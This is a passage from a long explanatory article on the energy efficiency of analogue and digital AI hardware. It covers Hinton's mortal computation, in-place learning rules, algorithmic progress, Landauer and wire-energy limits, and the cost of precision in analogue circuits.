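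Errors also cause trouble before a network is used, because most designers train it on a digital model of the analogue circuit. Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, describe a "simulation-reality gap" that widens as the system grows, because each device differs slightly from its model and a larger system has more devices. Sam Dillavou, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a longtime collaborator of Stern's, builds analogue circuits, and he and his co-authors say that variation between devices makes it harder for these circuits to compete with digital networks.

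### One multiplier for every model

A digital multiplier takes both of its numbers as inputs, so it can multiply by one weight and then by a different one a billionth of a second later. This reuse saves chip area. A resistor in a grid stores one weight and can multiply inputs only by that weight.

The flexibility of digital chips makes no difference while the model stays the same and mostly multiplies by fixed weights, but it matters a great deal when the model changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the best example. Around 2017 and 2018, AI researchers replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, with the transformer, which compares all the words with one another through attention. The transformer was a huge improvement, and its advantage grew with scale. GPUs could run it because it still came down to multiplying and adding.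 Attention would not have suited resistor grids designed for LSTMs, because it has no fixed weights to store.

*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) surveys many kinds of chip. Chips built for a fixed set of operations can be very efficient, but when a model includes an operation they don't support, such as a new version of attention, they have to send the data to another processor and back. The savings from analogue grids depend on how much of the model can run on them. If only part of it can, digital circuits and signal conversion can still use most of the energy.

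Suppose an analogue grid uses a hundredth of the energy that digital circuits need for the work it can take over. If that work used 60% of the original energy, the whole system would use 40.6% as much energy as before, or about 2.5 times less. If the share were 90%, the system would use about nine times less. A new kind of model that lowered the share from 90% to 60% would therefore cut the saving from about nine times to about 2.5 times, even if the grid worked as well as before.

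Digital chips lose some efficiency in this way too. According to Xu and colleagues, Google's tensor processing units work best on large, regular calculations and lose part of their advantage when calculations don't have the expected shapes. So flexibility is a matter of degree, with GPUs among the most flexible chips and resistor grids among the least. If Krishnamoorthy is right that researchers favour whatever current chips do well, the GPU's record of running every successful new model is less impressive than it looks, because researchers would have dropped ideas that ran badly on it.

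Another problem is that nobody knows in advance how to program a new analogue design. Stern said that researchers must work out from scratch how "every candidate for a neuromorphic computer", meaning a computer modelled on the brain, would learn. He expects the people who program such machines to need to know far more about the hardware than ordinary programmers do.

### Hinton's mortal and immortal computation

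Hinton introduced the third argument in a 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, which trains a network without sending error signals backwards through it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the weights in some machines are useful "only for that specific hardware instance", so the computation is mortal and "dies with the hardware". Hinton calls the computation in an ordinary computer immortal because the software is separate from the machine. If a GPU burns out, its owner can load the same weights onto another one and get the same model.

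The small grid described earlier shows why weights learned in imperfect devices don't transfer to other chips. Column A held the weights 1 and 3, as conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and inputs of 2 and 1 gave a total of 5. If the second resistor on a particular chip always comes out 10% below its setting, then setting it to 30 makes it behave like 27, and the total falls to 4.7. Training on this chip's own outputs will raise the setting to about 33.3, so that the resistor behaves like 30 and the total is 5 again. If the settings are then copied to a second chip whose resistor is accurate, that resistor will behave like 33.3, and the correction will make the total 5.33 instead of 5.

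If a chip has billions of resistors, each with its own flaw, copying its settings to another chip would also copy billions of corrections that don't fit the new one. Hinton proposed accepting this. In his abstract, he wrote that a machine that learns doesn't need its software to be separable from its hardware, so engineers could give up precise manufacturing and let each machine exploit the quirks of its own circuits. This would save energy and fabrication costs, but engineers could no longer copy what a machine had learned.

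The loss matters most during training. Developers train a large model by running many identical copies, each on different data. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in two copies. Training on the first copy's data would raise it by 0.020, and training on the second's would lower it by 0.010. The developer averages the two changes and sets the weight to 0.505 in both, so each copy benefits from the other's data. This method depends on the weight doing the same job in every copy. If the copies ran on analogue chips and each had adapted to its own chip's flaws, the weight would do a different job in each, and the average would combine corrections meant for different machines.

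Hinton thinks this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. His figure is plausible. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 5,000 times as many.

Digital copies of a model also exchange far more information at a time than people do by speaking. Hinton estimated in a lecture that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, while digital copies share trillions of bits each time they synchronise, according to notes published as *Hinton: Language as a Modelling Medium and Mortal Computation*. Llama 3 70B's weights fill 1.1 trillion bits, so his figure for digital copies is about right for a model of that size.

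Hinton's argument mostly doesn't apply to one common kind of analogue chip, which runs a model trained on digital machines. A company can keep the exact weights on file and program them into as many resistor grids as it likes. Each grid will contain slightly different errors, but when one breaks, the company still has the weights. The chip does have to match the digital model closely, and the simulation-reality gap makes this difficult. The mortality problem applies to machines that learn in their own devices, and so to any plan to save energy on training as well as on use.

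### Teaching a second machine

One reply is that a new machine can learn from the mortal machine it replaces by receiving the same inputs and adjusting itself until it gives the same outputs. Hinton described this method himself, but called it "a slow and painful process".

Transferring knowledge from one analogue machine to another needn't be as slow as human teaching. A human teacher can only pass on sentences, whereas a language model can output the probability it gave to every possible next token. Developers of digital models already train small models to imitate large ones this way, a method called distillation. The student model learns to imitate the teacher's outputs without copying its weights, so the two machines can have entirely different hardware flaws.

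The remaining problem is that an operator with 10,000 mortal machines would have to teach each one separately. A data centre can send Llama 3 70B's 140 gigabytes of weights to another digital machine in about 11 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection, and that machine can then run the same model. Whether mortal machines could still be worthwhile depends on how much energy it takes to teach each one and how long it lasts, and no one has measured either for a machine of useful size.

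Engineers could also measure how each device actually behaves, instead of copying its settings. In the example above, they would record that the second resistor behaves like 30 and set the next chip accordingly. This would make the computation less mortal, but it requires the precise measurement and programming that Hinton hoped to avoid.

A fast enough analogue machine might not need to pool its learning with other machines. Brains read slowly because neurons take milliseconds to respond. A circuit that took one microsecond per token could process Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens by itself in about 174 days. Nobody has built a self-training circuit anywhere near the required size.

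### Circuits that learn in place

Hinton's mortal machine needs a learning method that works even though nobody knows exactly what its circuits do. Backpropagation, the standard method on digital chips, doesn't qualify. It compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This requires an accurate record of what every layer did. Hinton wrote in 2023 that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

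The best-known alternative is equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017. It relies on the tendency of many physical systems to settle into a resting state by themselves. The trainer applies the inputs, lets the network settle and records its state, then pushes the output towards the right answer and lets the network settle again. Each element adjusts itself based on the difference between its own condition in the two states, with no information about the rest of the network.

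Dillavou and Stern (2021), in *Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, built a machine with their colleagues that learns by a closely related rule. It consists of a pair of identical networks of variable resistors. The first, the free network, receives only the inputs. The second, the clamped network, receives the same inputs and has its output held at or near the desired value. Each resistor's conductance then changes by an amount proportional to

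(Δ*V*_free)² − (Δ*V*_clamped)²

where Δ*V* is the voltage across that resistor in each network.

Two resistors are enough to show that this works. Connect them in a line between 1 volt and 0 volts, and take the voltage at the point between them as the output. If both have a conductance of 1, the output is 0.5 volts. The desired output is 0.6. In the clamped network the first resistor has 0.4 volts across it and the second has 0.6, while in the free network both have 0.5. The rule raises the first conductance by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 and changes the second by 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. Repeating the process gives:

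| Round | First conductance | Second conductance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 volts |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.551 volts |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.576 volts |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.589 volts |

The rule works because currents in a resistor network settle into the pattern that gives off the least heat. Forcing the output to a different value makes the network give off more heat, and this extra heat is zero only when the unforced output is already right. The rule adjusts each resistor to reduce the extra heat, which brings the output closer to the target.

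Device flaws do the most damage near the end of training. In the first round, the first resistor has to detect a difference of 0.09, so a comparison circuit that reads 0.02 too low only slows learning. By the fourth round the difference has shrunk to 0.009, and the same flaw makes the resistor lower its conductance when it should raise it. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) analyses how device bias reverses updates in this way and proposes a new learning rule.

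Dillavou and his colleagues found another solution, which they call overclamping. The trainer always moves the output by the same fixed amount in the right direction, so the difference between the two networks stays large enough to measure. When the remaining error is small, the resistors adjust for less time.

Their 2025 circuit has 32 self-adjusting elements joined at 16 points. Each element is a pair of transistors, one in each network, whose conductance depends on the charge stored on a shared capacitor. The researchers trained the circuit to sort points on a flat surface into two classes separated by a straight line, using between 1 and 64 examples, 7% of which had the wrong label. They were looking for double descent, a pattern common in large digital networks. As a network gains weights relative to its training data, its error on new examples first rises, because the network starts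 to fit the noise, and then falls again. The circuit showed this pattern only with overclamping.

This was an achievement for a machine with no processor, but the task was tiny. The circuit has 32 elements, but its results best matched those of a digital network with seven or eight adjustable weights, partly because conductances can't be negative and partly because the transistors can vary only over a limited range. Llama 3 70B has about two billion times as many weights as the circuit has elements.

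The prototypes also do not save energy yet. An earlier version with 32 elements covered about a metre by half a metre of circuit boards, and each element used about as much power as one parameter on Henri, a very energy-efficient supercomputer. Dillavou told Communications of the ACM that he expects an advantage to appear as the circuits grow. A GPU uses energy for every operation, whereas an analogue circuit uses energy for as long as it is on, so a circuit that settles three times as fast should use a third of the energy. Nobody has built these larger circuits yet, so their energy figures are calculated rather than measured. For example, *Unsupervised and probabilistic learning with Contrastive Local Learning Networks* (2025) estimates its circuit's energy by multiplying the circuit's power by the time its operations take.

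Much of the recent work has also been done in simulation. The circuits in *Physical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, are simulations modelled on those of Dillavou and colleagues. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) reports that larger simulated transistor networks learned harder machine-learning tasks and coped with realistic device flaws. It used simulation because testing many designs in hardware is slow and laborious. The results suggest that the learning rule can scale, but they don't show that thousands of real transistors would behave as the simulation assumes. Learning in the hardware itself was meant to avoid relying on such assumptions.

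Learning in place therefore answers only half of Hinton's argument. It lets analogue machines learn without an exact description of their circuits. But as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) points out, a network that learns to work around its hardware's flaws becomes tied to that hardware. Its settings become less useful to other circuits as it adapts to its own.

### Savings from better algorithms

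Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and these methods work on existing digital chips.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the amount of computing used to train it, *F*, as follows:

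*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The benefit of extra computing, *k*, averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, which were chosen because the models within a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size. The quality of the algorithms, *b*, rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the computing needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

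The rate is very uncertain. The first two Llama families give rates of about 5 and 4 times a year, while the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third family but found no strong reason to leave it out. Other estimates also differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate between 16 and 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, while an earlier study covering 2012 to 2023 put it at about 3. The high figure comes from following the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, and it includes improvements made after the first stage of training.

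Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because the company had improved the later stage of training, in which the model learns by trial and error. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He credits rapid algorithmic progress.

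According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and trial-and-error learning. Training a finished model accounts for only part of the computing needed to develop it.

Some of the best algorithms are also only worthwhile on large machines. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a fraction of the weights. The design might save 10% on a small training run and make a very large one four times as efficient. Better algorithms would then make good hardware more valuable instead of replacing it.

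If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold each year, it would drop by a factor of about 7,800 in five years, well beyond the thousandfold gain that Unconventional AI hopes to get from new hardware in the same time. Ho and colleagues count the operations needed to train a model, while Unconventional AI's goal is about hardware efficiency, so in principle a developer could have both gains, and they would multiply.

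New algorithms favour digital chips if analogue hardware can't run them. Suppose an analogue chip for training takes three years to go from design to data centre and can't use anything invented in the meantime. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, the chip would need to be 216 times as efficient as a digital chip to break even on arrival. If they became three times as efficient each year, it would need to be 27 times as efficient. But not every advance requires a new kind of calculation. In 2022 developers corrected a mistake about how large a model should be for a given amount of computing, and began training smaller models on more data. A change of that sort would help an analogue machine as much as a GPU.

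## How much more efficient digital chips can become

Digital hardware and algorithms both keep changing while an analogue chip is being developed. Each generation of digital chips uses less energy per operation, so an analogue design that beats today's GPU may lose to the one on sale when it reaches the market. How far digital chips can improve before they reach physical limits depends in large part on their wires.

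### Where a digital chip's energy goes

A chip signals a 1 by charging a wire, and the transistors attached to it, up to the supply voltage. It signals a 0 by draining the charge away. The energy held on the wire is

*E* = ½*CV*²

where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance. The power supply has to deliver twice this amount, because an equal share turns to heat in the transistor that does the charging. The stored half turns to heat later, when the wire drains. Each change of a bit therefore costs ½*CV*² on average, and a conventional chip gets none of it back.

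*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the capacitance of chip wires at about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. (CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from transistors.) At 0.7 volts, changing the bit on a one-millimetre wire takes about 0.05 picojoules. Moving a 16-bit number that far takes about 0.4 picojoules if half its bits change, while the arithmetic on it takes only about 0.15. Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy needed to move data a given distance, because a millimetre of wire has roughly the same capacitance whatever size the transistors are. Industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 show almost no improvement in capacitance per millimetre.

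Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off, once looked like a serious problem. At 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste about 520 watts while switched off. In the 2010s chip makers moved to FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a thin fin of silicon. These leak so little that the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt.

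Lowering the voltage would be the easiest way to save energy, but leakage still limits how far designers can go. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor's current drops by at most a factor of ten for every 60-millivolt reduction in gate voltage. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a circuit, a transistor would pass only about four times as much current when "on" as when "off". Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu cite work on a 16-bit multiplier that found the lowest total energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, the circuit becomes so slow that the extra leakage outweighs the switching energy saved. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the switching energy about twelvefold, but the chip would run much more slowly. It would also need far less electrical noise than the chip in the earlier table of errors, which made 300 billion errors a second at 0.2 volts.

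### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer published his principle about the heat of erasing a bit in 1961, and a simple picture shows where the limit comes from. Think of the bit as a single gas molecule in a box, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. Erasing the bit means making it 0 whatever it was before. A piston can do this by pushing in from the right until the molecule has only the left half of the box. The molecule pushes back, and halving its space slowly at a constant temperature *T* takes an amount of work

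*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. The molecule ends up with the same energy it started with, so all the work leaves as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

*Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook page, gives the same result in terms of entropy. Erasing a bit removes one bit of disorder from the memory, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder, in the form of heat. The page calls the principle "somewhat disputed", but everyone in the arguments below accepts it.

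A bit held by only that much energy would be useless, because heat would keep flipping it. If an energy barrier of height *E* separates the 0 from the 1, the chance of an error is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). The table gives the barrier in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is the energy an electron gains from one volt.

| Energy barrier | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Chance of an error | Errors at 10¹⁸ events a second |
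|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 eV | 1 | 50% | Half of all events |
| 0.1 eV | 6 | 2% | 2 × 10¹⁶ a second |
| 1 eV | 56 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | About 16 a second |
| 1.45 eV | 81 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | About one a month |

A reliable switch needs an energy barrier 50 to 100 times the Landauer limit. Switching quickly takes more energy, just as pushing a piston quickly takes more work than pushing it slowly. A conventional chip also throws away the whole barrier energy every time a switch flips, which the laws of physics don't require.

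### A forecast of the ceiling

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate the most operations per joule that a conventional digital chip could ever perform. They considered 4-bit operations, the cheapest that seemed useful for neural networks, and added up two costs:

*E* = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × *V*²)

They estimated that a transistor switch would take between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. They based the number of switches on a known design for a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any moment, so their low estimate is 30. Their high estimate is 3,000, to allow for control circuits. They assumed that each switch charges one wire, 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, with a capacitance between a tenth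 of today's level and today's level. They left out leakage because they found it was negligible.

At the geometric middle of every range, the switches and the wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu drew random values from all the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. This is higher than the sum of the two middle values because the ranges are wide and whichever energy use turns out larger makes up most of the total.

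The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so the paper divides its lower-precision estimate by 16 to compare it with the H100. That leaves room for a roughly 200-fold improvement. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so anything from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising.

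This forecast rests on engineering judgement, and its central figure is still about 70,000 times the Landauer limit. It is optimistic because it counts only the wire lengths inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data over longer distances to and from memory, which uses most of the energy in running a large model. However, its definition of a conventional chip excludes several designs that might do better, including analogue circuits, in-memory computing and circuits that recover their switching energy.

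### How much of the room recent chips have used

Progress since then can be measured from the makers' specifications. Nvidia rates its 2026 GPU, Rubin, at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. The advertised 50 × 10¹⁵ includes calculations that the chip skips because a value is zero. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, the chip's power rating rose from a planned 1,800 watts to 2,300. *Chart of the Day* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, also gives 2,300 watts, along with the power ratings of Nvidia's earlier chips, and Wccftech lists those chips' speeds. For the competing MI455X, released in July 2026, AMD gives 20.1 × 10¹⁵ and 40.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 and 4 bits but no power figure, so the table uses the 1,700 watts that Tom's Hardware reported as a projection.

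| Chip | Power | Trillion 8-bit operations per joule | Room left at 8 bits | Trillion 4-bit operations per joule | Room left at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 2.9 | 410-fold | No 4-bit mode | n/a |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | 4.2 | 280-fold | 8.3 | 560-fold |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 3.6 | 330-fold | 10.7 | 440-fold |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 7.6 | 150-fold | 15.2 | 310-fold |
| AMD MI455X | about 1,700 W | 11.8 | 100-fold | 23.7 | 200-fold |

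The remaining room for improvement is the gap between current chips and the forecast's central estimate, converted to 8 bits as before. At 8 bits, the best 2026 chip is about four times as efficient as the H100, so two of the nearly nine possible doublings have already happened. At 16 bits, the precision Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu used for their own comparison, Rubin is only about 1.2 times as efficient as the H100. It would have to improve about 170-fold to reach the central estimate, and the MI455X about 100-fold.

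Much of the recent gain has therefore come from using fewer bits. Most of these chips do only about twice as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 8, while the forecast's rule predicts four times as many. This is probably because much of the energy a real chip uses depends on the number of bits moved, which only halves. The number of bits can't keep falling for long either, because four is already low and a weight can't have fewer than one.

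If efficiency kept improving at the 40% a year reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), digital chips would take about 14 years to reach a ceiling 100 times their current efficiency. If the ceiling were five times lower or higher, they would take about 9 or 18 years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency, so electricity use has not fallen.

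Specifications give a chip's peak arithmetic speed, but users care about tokens. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares racks of 72 GPUs running the same language model, DeepSeek R1, using measurements the cloud company CoreWeave made on an early Rubin rack. At up to 100 tokens a second per user, Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra. At 200 tokens a second per user, it produced about four times as many. Nvidia's headline figure of ten times is true only against the original Blackwell running year-old software. It would be just as easy to exaggerate an analogue chip's advantage by choosing an old baseline.

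Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is only about 1.4 times as efficient as Blackwell Ultra's, so most of the remaining gain must come from elsewhere. Rubin reads its memory 2.8 times as fast. It can also store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, which the chip looks up as it multiplies. Including the tables, this takes 3.125 bits per weight, so fetching a weight takes about a fifth of the energy needed for a 16-bit one. Ibarra and colleagues point out that accuracy will depend on how well the developer chooses the tables, because 512 weights share each one.

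ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes another saving. Rubin can drop the two smaller values of every four while the model is running, and in Nvidia's test results accuracy stayed close to that of the full calculation. The forecast's ceiling doesn't apply to this saving because it reduces the number of operations rather than making each one more efficient.

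### Whether wires have a minimum cost

Jacob Cannell saw less room for improvement, for a different reason. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argued that physics sets a minimum on the energy wires use, and that both chips and brains are already close to it. If he were right, general AI would become possible only when conventional hardware had nearly stopped improving, and chips much more efficient than the brain would be out of reach.

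Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about one nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron with one electronvolt of energy. A bit moves along the wire one tile at a time, and each step uses at least the energy needed for one reliable bit. At one electronvolt per nanometre, this comes to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell thought lower voltages and a lot of error correction might reduce this to 10. Real chip wires use between 10 and 100, and he considered this match strong evidence for his model.

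The physicist Steven Byrnes replied in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that the tiles don't exist. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire is raised over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in about a picosecond, a hundred times faster than the voltage is changing. The voltage therefore rises along the whole wire together, and no part of the wire holds a different bit from its neighbour. The Landauer limit applies to erasing or overwriting a bit, and neither happens along the wire.

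A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tile model to papers by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and colleagues about a hypothetical processor packed as densely as possible. In that design, each switch has to copy its output to about four others over very short wires. Each tile's energy is the amount needed to make these copies, which means ensuring that an electron reaches the end of each wire. The same papers use the ordinary capacitance formula for long wires.

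Byrnes explained the match with real chips as a coincidence. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a clear signal, some twenty times its thermal noise. But the transistors at either end need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so designers run the wire at 500 too, about 700 times more than it requires. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so the wire uses roughly half a million times more energy than it needs. With typical capacitances this comes to about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to the bottom of Cannell's range.

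The coaxial cable mentioned earlier was another attempt to beat the proposed minimum. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes a calculation from a comment by a LessWrong user called spxtr. If one watt is sent into 100 metres of the cable at 5 gigahertz, less than 0.1 watts reaches the far end and about 0.9 watts turns to heat. By the formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the remaining signal can carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the bit rate and the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Even with a hundred times more noise, spxtr estimated, this figure would barely rise.

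The example assumes a perfect receiver and ignores the energy the receiver would use, but it still shows that metal wires in general have no minimum of 10 femtojoules per millimetre. Cannell later regretted calling the limit "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off between energy and space. He still thought it significant that nerve fibres and copper wires use similar amounts of energy for their size.

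The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputed the claim on thermodynamic grounds in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, so there is no minimum energy needed to move a bit. Reliability needn't take extra energy either. The energy barrier around a bit has to be high while the machine is using it, but in principle the machine can recover most of that energy afterwards. Cannell answered that he had only meant conventional computers, which throw the energy away, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. The two went on arguing about how little energy a machine could use to erase one particular bit with near certainty. When DaemonicSigil published calculations in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Cannell objected that they gave the average energy over many bits,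 some of which would come out wrong.

Cannell's physical argument fails at the step from erasing bits to moving them, but his estimate for ordinary chips holds up better. He put GPUs within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limits, and the range from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu starts at a factor of about 40. Both estimates assume that wires keep running at the voltages transistors need. Erdil also took part in the dispute and won a share of the contest prize for pressing both sides to specify where they disagreed. Cannell's separate estimate for an analogue synapse is based on noise rather than wires, so it belongs in the discussion of precision.

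The dispute leaves open whether anyone can lower the voltage on the wires. Byrnes listed several ideas, most of them from Eli Yablonovitch of the University of California, Berkeley, whose research centre on the problem received $50 million over ten years. One is to step the voltage up with a tiny converter in front of every transistor, perhaps by squeezing a piezoelectric crystal, which produces a voltage under pressure. Another is a switch with moving parts, which could carry many electrons' worth of charge and so respond to a much smaller voltage. Some of these ideas have worked in laboratories. Byrnes considers the physics sound but is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for any of them to reach a factory.

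### Chips built for one kind of model

Designers can also save energy by giving up some of a chip's flexibility. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu guess that at least a third of the chip serves this kind of arithmetic, and even a third is about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers need.

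Cutting that overhead has brought modest gains so far. In Epoch AI's 2024 comparison, Meta's in-house chip performed 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, 50% more than the H100. Google's newest tensor processing units come in separate versions for training and inference. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the training chip does about twice as much work per watt as the previous generation, close to what the usual trend would give over two years.

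Keeping the weights on the chip has brought much larger gains, because it reduces the energy spent fetching them. IBM's NorthPole, which Dharmendra Modha and colleagues described in the journal Science in 2023, is a digital chip that mixes memory and arithmetic circuits and has no external memory. In tests on the physical chip, it processed 25 times as many pictures per joule on a standard image-recognition network as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. This result is a useful baseline for analogue chips that also leave their weights in place. The network was small, though, and NorthPole has only 224 megabytes of memory, so Llama 3 70B would need more than 150 of the chips even at 4 bits per weight.

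The start-up Taalas went further and built a model's weights into the circuit. Its first chip, announced in February 2026, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The company reported about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, at a tenth of the power of conventional hardware. It achieved this partly by reducing many weights to 3 bits, which made the model's answers somewhat worse.

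A chip with fixed weights is even less flexible than a resistor grid, which can be reprogrammed, so each new model needs a new chip. At the sixfold yearly pace of algorithmic progress described earlier, better software would match a tenfold power advantage in about 15 months, if the saving carried over from training to everyday use. Such a chip makes sense for a model that many people will keep using after better ones exist, but much less for a laboratory trying to build general AI, which replaces its best model several times a year.

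### Getting the switching energy back

Reversible logic goes after the energy that a conventional chip throws away each time a wire drains. If the supply jumps straight to its full voltage, charging a wire turns ½*CV*² to heat. If it rises steadily over a time *t* instead, the current is smaller and the heat is

(*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²

where *R* is the resistance along the way. Suppose *RC* is 10 picoseconds, which is how long the wire takes to respond to a sudden change. Spreading the charging over a full nanosecond would cut the heat to 2% of the usual amount. The supply can then take the stored charge back by lowering its voltage just as gradually.

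A wire can return its charge this way only if the circuit has enough information to undo the calculation that set the wire's value. The output of an AND gate isn't always enough, because a 0 could have come from inputs of 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A reversible design therefore keeps the inputs, or enough information to reconstruct them, until it has undone the calculation, which takes extra circuits. The slower switching also requires more hardware, since a chip that runs at a tenth of the speed needs ten times the hardware to do the same work in the same time.

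Digital chips could become far more efficient. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers and then discarding them erases at most eight bits, for which the Landauer limit is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu forecast that conventional chips will at best use about 9,000 times as much energy. They left reversible circuits out of their forecast because using them would mean substantially redesigning chips so that signals arrive at precisely the right moments.

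Practical results are far behind this. In 2025 the British start-up Vaire Computing showed a test chip that recovered part of its switching energy. Recovering half would double a circuit's efficiency, but ordinary chips improve that much in about two years. Cannell, who expects reversible computing to matter eventually, described it in 2023 as "the field of a single lone researcher and some grad students", referring to the American engineer Michael Frank. Cannell also doubted that the most efficient versions would suit conditions on Earth. Heat and stray radiation easily disrupt a machine that works close to the Landauer limit, and he expected such computers to be larger than a brain.

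## What precision costs an analogue circuit

Precision mostly determines whether an analogue circuit can compete with digital chips, which are still improving. The circuit has to use more charge or measure more often to make its signal clearer against the noise, and both take energy.

### Why one more bit takes about four times the energy

Suppose a capacitor stores a number as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt. Heat makes that voltage fluctuate, with a standard deviation of

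σ = √(*kT*/*C*)

where *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and *C* is the capacitance. A capacitor of 1 femtofarad fluctuates by about 2 millivolts, and one of 4 femtofarads by about 1 millivolt. Halving the noise doubles the number of voltages that a circuit can distinguish, which is one more bit of precision. But it takes four times the capacitance, and charging the capacitor takes *CV*² from the power supply, so the extra bit costs four times the energy.

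Putting joules on this requires a rule for how many bits a noisy voltage is worth. Garg, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks*, compare the noise with rounding error. Rounding to *B* bits divides the range into 2^*B* steps and creates an error with a variance of (*V*/2^*B*)²/12. If the thermal noise has the same variance, the voltage is worth *B* bits, and

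*CV*² = 12*kT* × 4^*B*

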